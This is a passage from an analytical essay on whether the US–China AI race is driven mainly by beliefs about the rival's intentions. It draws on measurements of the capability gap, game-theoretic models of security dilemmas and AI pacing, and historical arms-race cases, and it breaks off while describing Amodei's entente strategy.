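# Is the US–China AI race mainly driven by beliefs about the rival's intentions?

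## The question and its rival explanations

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and for several years American officials, executives and commentators have described the two countries' efforts as a race. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race" in a clip that introduces the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Chinese officials reject the description. When asked about the global AI race on 5 June 2026, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

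A foreign ministry would talk that way whatever its government was doing, so Mao's answer is weak evidence on its own. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar view from the evidence in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that China does not yet appear bent on racing, and they worry that American talk of a race could push Beijing into one. If they are right, the rivalry comes largely from what Americans believe about Chinese intentions. Otherwise, it would continue even if those beliefs were corrected.

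### What counts as a race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) has the most usable definition of racing. An actor races to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its decisions about the most advanced AI are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. Here, AGI means AI that matches people at most mental work, though the paper's own definition is stricter and requires matching the most competent humans in every field. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In what follows, an AI race is a situation that fits the definition of racing, and the race claim is the claim, true or not, that the United States and China are in one.

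By this definition, whether a country is racing depends on its motive, not its speed. Two countries can both invest heavily in AI without racing, and one can race even if its rival does not. A race also needs a finish line; as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, there is no such thing as a GDP race. Their finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy, has no comparable end point, so a country that cares mostly about diffusion can compete hard without racing.

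It is doubtful that even American conduct meets this standard. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI had begun. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China, which would be odd if its main aim were to reach AGI first.

### From 2017 to December 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States imposed its first broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at lower cost and upset stock markets worldwide. In July 2025 the Trump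 administration declared in its action plan that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. In August Beijing issued AI Plus, its plan for using AI across the economy, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under conditions. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for a while. That month Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai, criticised the "overextension of the concept of national security", DW reported. On 8 September, shortly before an expected visit by Xi to Washington, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs to extract its abilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes that accusation alongside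 the run of Chinese releases. Within days Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, Elon Musk and others were calling for slower AI development, and China's foreign ministry was warning against "spreading threat narratives", in the words of Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. By late November Washington had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and at the start of December Americans were still arguing about how large a lead over China would make it safe to slow down.

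### Four explanations

Arguments about the race often mix two kinds of belief about a rival. Beliefs about capabilities concern how good Chinese models are and how fast they improve. Beliefs about intentions concern whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, and what it would do with the power if it succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it confers a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. The first two are about technology, while the other two rest mostly on judgments about the rival's intentions. Americans learned a good deal from R1 about what DeepSeek's engineers could build and almost nothing about what the Communist Party wanted, yet people on all sides took it as news about the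 race.

The belief explanation holds that the main cause of the race is what each country believes about the other's intentions. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a China determined to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Belief in this story could make it true through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. A stronger version of the explanation adds projection, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, in which Americans assume that China wants what they would want and would act as they would.

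If beliefs about the rival drive the race, behaviour should change when information about the rival changes. American policy should soften after good evidence that Beijing is not seeking AGI, and harden after good evidence that it is. Projection makes this test somewhat less reliable, because a belief that never came from evidence about China may not change in response to such evidence. If American policy stays the same after reassuring news, the fear could be well founded or it could be pure projection. Researchers can distinguish the two by examining where the belief came from, and whether people's forecasts of Chinese conduct resemble their own plans for American conduct more closely than they resemble anything Chinese planners have written or done.

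A commercial explanation does not require sincere fear of the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to the new president. It carried the line "America Must Win the AI War" and a link to a five-point plan. In the Brookings discussion, former Obama adviser David Edelman thinks race talk in the United States mostly justifies policy after the fact. The host, Ryan Hass, notes that officials use it to explain their push for more energy production and lighter regulation.

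The other half of the commercial account is that American firms are racing one another. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, says in the same conversation that competition among the American laboratories to reach AGI first drives their spending on computing, which he expects to pass a trillion dollars in the following year. This fits the definition of an AI race above, but the rivals are other American firms. If commerce explains the firms' behaviour, they should respond to revenue and domestic competitors. OpenAI would react to a strong release from Anthropic much as it does to one from DeepSeek, and it would keep up the pace if every Chinese laboratory closed. Firms should also talk more about the race with China when a regulation threatens their profits. OpenAI has already argued that restrictions on copyrighted training material would damage America's prospects against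 China.

The strongest case that the rivalry is real is that the two governments have opposed interests, both understand the situation correctly, and each would be foolish to relax. Edelman, though sceptical of American rhetoric, thinks the race is more "baked into the dynamic in China" than it is in the United States. A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the leading Chinese models are close to the American frontier and can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although their energy use and slow responses have so far held back wide deployment. It adds that the United States cannot control these models because they are released for anyone to download. Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), has an editorial preface that tells readers to approach the report critically, as a product of confrontational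 thinking meant to win support for suppressing China. Tone aside, the preface agrees with a fair amount of the report, and observes that the spread of Chinese AI, 5G and solar technology is beginning to break an American monopoly on which American hegemony rests.

If the conflict is real, accurate information about Chinese plans should not calm it and might well make Americans more worried. But the two countries can have a real conflict over military power, cyber operations or export markets without either of them pursuing AGI. Evidence of such a conflict would justify many American fears, even though the claim that they are racing to build AGI would still be false.

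Lastly, each government may be using AI to solve problems at home. Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to raise productivity as the population ages and the workforce shrinks. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describe growth as the motive on both sides, with America betting on frontier models and China on widespread adoption. They put American growth in the first half of 2025 at 0.1 per cent excluding spending on data centres and related equipment, which gives Washington a strong reason to keep that spending going even without a rival. China had about 2.03 million factory robots at work in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States.

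If domestic goals drive the race, spending should follow those goals whatever the rival does. An American pause would leave Chinese spending on factory AI roughly unchanged, and a Chinese breakthrough would not shift money from applications to giant training runs. A preference for diffusion, or spreading the use of AI, is also hard to measure. Gray and Gary cite one survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, but also a Microsoft estimate that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China use AI, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. A country that wants diffusion may also want frontier AI.

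These explanations can all be partly true, and a senator, a laboratory head and a provincial official in Zhejiang may have different motives. Many events also fit several explanations. If an American company doubles its computing budget after a strong Chinese release, its leaders may fear the Chinese Communist Party, or they may fear losing customers to a cheaper product. Telling these motives apart requires a comparison, for instance with how the company responded to an equally strong release from an American competitor.

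### How far behind Chinese models are

In late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to nine months, which is close to the average gap since 2023.

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores on many tests into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, ranging from four to fourteen. The lag is how long ago the leading models first reached a Chinese model's current score. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, slightly above the 144.0 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, so it was about four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, practically the same as Qwen3, but its lag was twice as long because Chinese scores had not risen since July.

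The scores are also only modestly precise. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a range of 141.0 to 147.2 and estimates that the frontier has climbed about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the range for that one model spans about five months of frontier progress.

The American government's own estimate is a little higher. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models like students and test questions like exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

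p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which gives 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and approaches certainty as ability pulls ahead. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, gives equal weight to five fields (cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and reads the lag off the resulting trend lines.

DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of only about two months, less than CAISI's estimate, because the two used different tests. On a university mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the scores. But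 CAISI is hardly neutral. Under the Trump administration's action plan, it must evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. The best reason to trust its result is that Epoch AI, which has no such mandate, reached a similar figure.

How close Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes to the best American models depends on what one measures and when. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted 19 wins over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 did much less well in cyber tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of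 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Although the model had not become any worse, it fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September in the Artificial Analysis ranking, a widely used comparison of models.

Some published figures compare open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with closed ones, rather than China with the United States. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found a gap between them of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, readers can easily mistake these figures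 for China's lag, but a Chinese company may keep its best model closed and an American one may release its weights.

Percentage gaps also mislead because most good models score close together near the top of a test, so a few points can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University found a 2.7 per cent gap between the top American and Chinese models, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record".

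By late November the gap had widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, though a recent change of method accounts for a small part of the difference. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the lag could reach nine months as chips become harder to get and American firms get better at blocking distillation. The CNAS report's range of three to twelve months covers nearly everyone's estimates.

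None of these numbers measures how long China would need to catch up if American laboratories stood still, which is what matters for pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress in the most capable models. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Her evidence comes from conversations on a single trip. But the alarm she describes, that China is always "catching up", has persisted through three years in which the measured gap mostly stayed within the same range of a few months. Such a stable capability gap cannot by itself explain changes in people's fears.

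## Theory: how beliefs can cause a race

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. The usual explanation starts from the security dilemma, and the standard account of it is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He writes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few defences of that kind. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid foreign coasts and cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built a battle fleet before the First World War, the British correctly saw it as a weapon against them, but they often missed that the Royal Navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

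Jervis explains the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference if they play only once. Much of the argument about AI is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

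How much trust a state needs depends mainly on what happens if it holds back and its rival does not. Jervis considers fear of that outcome the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see, while a more fragile one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet head start, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. In arguments about AI, the corresponding fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. People who think a lead of a few months could become permanent will find almost no amount of trust sufficient.

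Leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. In 1903 a British official, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither country built.

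### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Governments can misread each other in ways that make both threats and concessions backfire. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, summarises two models that Jervis contrasted in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, expecting better behaviour. The rival becomes frightened and more hostile, so the first government decides that it was too soft and threatens more. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to satisfy a rival. The rival takes them for weakness, demands more, and keeps pushing even after the first government has decided to stand firm. The remedy is firmness from the start.

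The same evidence can support opposite policies. Suppose Washington restricts chip sales and Beijing responds by spending heavily on its own chipmakers. A spiral theorist sees a frightened government protecting itself against being cut off and recommends easing the restrictions, while a deterrence theorist sees an ambitious rival and recommends tightening them before it catches up. Beijing's response cannot settle the argument, because an insecure China and an expansionist China would both be likely to respond this way. If the chance of that response is 90 per cent for an insecure China and 95 per cent for an expansionist one, an observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should end up only about 51 per cent confident that China is expansionist. To learn more, the observer needs to see China do something that one kind of government would be much more likely to do than the other.

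People who know their own motives find it hard to see how they look to others. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. Jervis describes this as a failure of empathy, in which officials assume that the rival knows their weapons are defensive. But sympathy for a rival's fears can also be dangerous. The British were inclined to think that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Jervis says their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, and that it helped to destroy Europe.

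According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, concessions are more dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when it is strong, and when what it gains makes it stronger. China is strong, and the chips it buys today help it train better models later. Someone who thinks American fears are exaggerated could therefore still be wary of selling China the best chips.

Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and separates them from "tragic spirals that stem from security competition". Two governments that understand each other correctly can still arm in response to each other. Evidence that each American step provokes a Chinese one would therefore show that a spiral exists, but not that either side had misperceived the other.

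### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race to build superintelligence or to hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States. China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both, so this is a Stag Hunt. Let p be the chance, in American eyes, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth, on average,

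4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Holding back is at least as good as racing for the United States when 4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p ≥ 2/3, where p is the probability it assigns to China holding back. If the American government puts p at 0.8, it should hold back, since its expected payoff is 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. If it puts p at 0.5, it should race, since holding back gives 2 and racing gives 2.5. Its best choice can change with its belief about China, even if China behaves the same way in both cases.

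Beliefs about what China would do with a lead affect the payoff for holding back while China races, which is 0 in the table. An American who would use a decisive lead to subdue China, as some have proposed, may assume that China would do the same to the United States, and put that payoff at −2. Holding back is then worth 6p − 2, and the p needed to justify it rises from 67 to 80 per cent. Projection of this kind could therefore cause a race even if Americans thought China would probably hold back.

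Now add a private gain from racing, c, which the United States collects whatever China does. It could be company profits, or economic growth that a government badly needs. Racing is worth 2 + p + c, and restraint pays only when

p ≥ (2 + c)/3.

If c is 0.5, Americans must be 83 per cent sure that China will hold back for holding back to be their own better choice. If c is 0.9, they must be 97 per cent sure. Once c exceeds 1, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so racing is the better choice whatever they believe China will do.

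Beliefs are the main driver when c is below 1 in both countries. Each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would, and race otherwise, so expectations alone decide which happens. If c is above 1 only in China, China will race whatever it expects the United States to do, and Americans who expect it to race are right. If c is above 1 in the United States, the Americans will race whatever they learn about China. Gains from racing matter even when c is below 1, because the larger they are, the less doubt about the rival it takes to start a race. A company's desire for profit and a general's fear of China can therefore together produce a policy that neither would have justified alone.

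Talk of a race can also change p. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) describe the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accept that the rhetoric reflects some real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead the world. But the rhetoric could still be self-fulfilling. Suppose c is 0 and each country thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both do. American politicians then begin to say that the country must win the AI race. Officials in Beijing lower their estimate to 60 per cent, which is below the threshold, so China speeds up. The Americans notice and speed up too. Each country is now right to expect the other to race, which makes the politicians' talk of a race look accurate from the start.

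### How little doubt is enough

The worked example takes p as given. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed how a tiny doubt can grow until it makes a race certain. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds pays a cost that only it knows, and gains a small amount, μ, if the other does not build. A country that does not build loses d if the other does, and d is larger than any possible cost. A country whose cost is below μ will build whatever the other does, but such countries are very rare.

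Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, μ is 1 and d is 125. There is only a 1 per cent chance that a given country will always build. A country with a cost of 2 would never build just for the gain, but a 1 per cent chance of losing 125 is enough to make it build. The same is true of every country with a cost up to 2.24. Its rival can work this out too, and must now allow for a 2.24 per cent chance of facing a builder, so it will build at any cost up to about 3.8. By the fifteenth round of this reasoning, every country builds. Yet there was a 98 per cent chance that neither country was the kind that always builds, in which case both would have preferred that nobody build.

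The chain runs to the end if

F(k) × d ≥ k

for every possible cost k, where F(k) is the probability that a country's cost is k or less. An even spread of costs always meets this condition. If low-cost countries are rare enough, the chain breaks part of the way up, and restraint becomes possible. It also breaks if either country's preferences become public, because it needs doubt on both sides. Americans would therefore not need proof that Beijing is benign. It might be enough to know that its motives almost certainly fall within some moderate range.

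Talking can make a race less likely, even though nothing enforces what the two sides say. When aggressive countries are rare enough, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which an exchange of messages cuts the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero. Ordinary countries send a peaceful message, and so do the most aggressive ones, who want their rivals unarmed. Moderately tough countries send a hostile message because they care most about knowing what the other will do. Hitler, for example, agreed in 1935 to keep his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, a promise he never intended to keep. Because the most dangerous countries send the same peaceful message as harmless ones, there is one more reason to give little weight to the Chinese foreign ministry's denials.

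The model covers a single decision and assumes that the two countries' motives are unrelated and that distrust causes conflict. Baliga and Sjöström say their paper cannot settle the old argument over whether to reassure or deter the Soviet Union. They add that the hidden variable could just as well be a private benefit from arming, such as prestige or the support of an important constituency. That benefit has the same role as c in the worked example, so a government will always build if its benefit is large enough.

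### What better information about capabilities does

If mistaken beliefs cause races, accurate information ought to calm them. It may not, at least when the information concerns capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states developing a dangerous technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s, and state i beats state j with probability

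exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and when m is very large the better performer always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

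When both states know each other's capabilities and m is extremely large, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, the leader takes half of all possible precautions when the gap is 0.45, but only a tenth when it is 0.09. States can therefore take more precautions if they learn they are far apart, but will cut corners if they learn they are close. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities makes a race safer, except when small leads are highly decisive. In the example they plot, this effect reverses at m = 6.

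Accurate news can even start a race. Americans underestimated Soviet progress on satellites until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had given the American programme little priority, then sped it up, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

The model does not specify how many months' lead counts as small, so it leaves open whether the present American lead is small. It also does not test whether misread intentions cause races, because it assumes that both states always want to win and that each knows how hostile the other is. The states choose only how careful to be. For the belief explanation, the model implies only that perfect knowledge of Chinese capabilities would not necessarily slow the Americans down, and in some conditions would speed them up.

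### When the technology itself is the danger

Some recent models add the possibility that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a rival that saw the project coming might attack it before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Both countries should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

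Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. Their text implies 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, although their printed table reverses these. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9. A government would need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, compared with 67 per cent in the earlier example, so even a far from perfect inspection system could work.

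Nearly all of that difference comes from the 10, which Katzke and Futerman chose to represent their view of the dangers. Although their paper is about how dangerous the technology is, a separate example in it shows that the decision to build can depend on a guess about China. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about survival would build it, because 10 is less than 20. If Americans put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent instead, the same government would hold back.

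The inspection argument also depends on superintelligence requiring huge data centres that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn the danger into a variable. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing improves its chance of winning at the price of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. The model also includes the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about the technology. If the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

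- With C below about 1.6, both states race.
- With C between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to.
- With C above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

Beliefs about the rival decide the outcome only in the middle range. This range is wide, but its limits drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause out of caution while the laggard races to overtake it.

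Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as a fact that both states know, and they leave beliefs about it for later work. They argue that concern is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls of Americans, and the safety summits and institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows very little about how worried the Chinese government is, and in the middle range a moratorium requires both governments to be worried enough.

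*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two profit-seeking firms. Each firm can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

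Pacing gets harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps more reliably in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where states choose once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care about disaster only because it ends their profits, which probably makes restraint look harder than it would be for governments with populations to protect.

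### Why reassurance is hard

A government that wants only safety still has to convince its rival of that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an especially hard case, in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. China might attack to prevent this unless it believed that the United States would leave it alone. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but China might attack merely because it feared one. Chinese military researchers have already treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

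Theorists study promises like this as signalling games, in which one player has a type, such as restrained or aggressive, that the other cannot see. A signal is informative only if an aggressive player would lose more than it gained by faking it. For example, a president who publicly promises to respect China's sovereignty damages their own reputation by breaking the promise. If an aggressive president would lose 15 from that damage and gain 10 from breaking the promise, China can believe it.

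Powerful AI upsets this in two ways. First, it could raise the gain from 10 to 1,000 and leave the cost at 15, so an aggressive president would make the promise, wait for the advantage and then break it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a country's character can change. Great power may change the person who holds it, and presidents leave office, so China could trust the current president completely and still fear the next one.

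The remedy the paper presents as most promising in principle is to make aggression hard or impossible, rather than merely more damaging to the aggressor, but some of the methods it discusses depend on technology that does not exist yet. Promises alone are weak, partly because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. But China may not be certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, or that it would use one, so modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack.

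The same difficulties apply to Americans assessing China. They could accept good evidence that Beijing is not seeking AGI today and still worry about what it will want in 2030. If American policy then stayed the same, the reason would be doubt about the future rather than projection.

### Three historical cases

Past weapons programmes provide a rough test of the belief explanation. If a mistaken belief about a rival drove a programme, that programme should have slowed once the government learned of the mistake.

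The missile gap is the best-known case of American alarm about a rival that was actually behind. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with 40 of their own. The mistake came more from Soviet deception than from projection, and the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, obviously stood to gain from a high estimate.

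By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and most of the build-up came after it discovered that there was no missile gap. This is a problem for the belief explanation, although big weapons programmes take years to stop and Americans could reasonably expect the Soviet Union to build more. The mistaken estimate can explain the early urgency much better than the eventual size of the force. An equally large mistake about AI capabilities is less likely now, because outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release.

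The Allies were right to fear Hitler's intentions, and Germany did have a nuclear programme, but they overestimated its progress towards an atomic bomb. Uncertainty about how far German scientists had got helped push the United States to spend 0.4 per cent of GDP on the Manhattan Project by 1944. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

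The Manhattan Project also supports the idea that people take more risks as the finish line becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and many scientists still published their results openly. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a weapon, and they pressed ahead although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some were still worried on the day of the first test, in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for starting the project, but by then the Americans had other reasons to finish it, including the war with Japan.

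The Soviet biological weapons programme is a case of misplaced trust. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed the 1972 treaty that banned them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme in closed cities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, killed more than 100 people. This is a strong precedent for anyone who thinks Beijing would cheat on an AI agreement.

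Moscow had also misread Washington. Soviet biologists said they put speed ahead of safety partly because the Americans might catch up. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme before leaving for the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This looks like projection, since the Soviets were themselves breaking the treaty.

The United States came to little harm from its mistake about Moscow because Soviet germ weapons never cancelled out American nuclear weapons. In the terms of the worked example, the payoff for holding back alone was not very bad. A similar mistake about Beijing would do as little harm only if superintelligence left the US nuclear deterrent intact.

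## American writing about Chinese intentions

The Soviet biologists who assumed the Americans were breaking the germ weapons treaty were attributing their own conduct to a rival. Critics of the race claim think American writers make the same mistake about China. Their main evidence is that these writers want the United States to use a lead in AI much as they fear China would.

A resemblance between the aims Americans attribute to China and America's own aims is, by itself, weak evidence of projection. Americans who predicted after Hiroshima that the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb were assuming that it would want what the United States had wanted, and it tested one in August 1949. To show projection, a critic also needs Chinese evidence of different aims.

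| | Chinese evidence supports the forecast | Chinese evidence points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast resembles American plans | The belief is probably accurate, whatever first prompted it | Projection is the likeliest explanation |
| Forecast differs from American plans | Ordinary inference from Chinese conduct | Some other mistake, such as treating China as a second Soviet Union |

There is often no good Chinese evidence either way, because no country has ever had superintelligence and outsiders can see only part of what Beijing plans. When an account of Chinese intentions matches something familiar to the writer, the writer may have used it to fill that gap, though the account could still be right.

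### Plans for an American lead

The "entente strategy" that Amodei set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is probably the best-known plan. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build more powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use the AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

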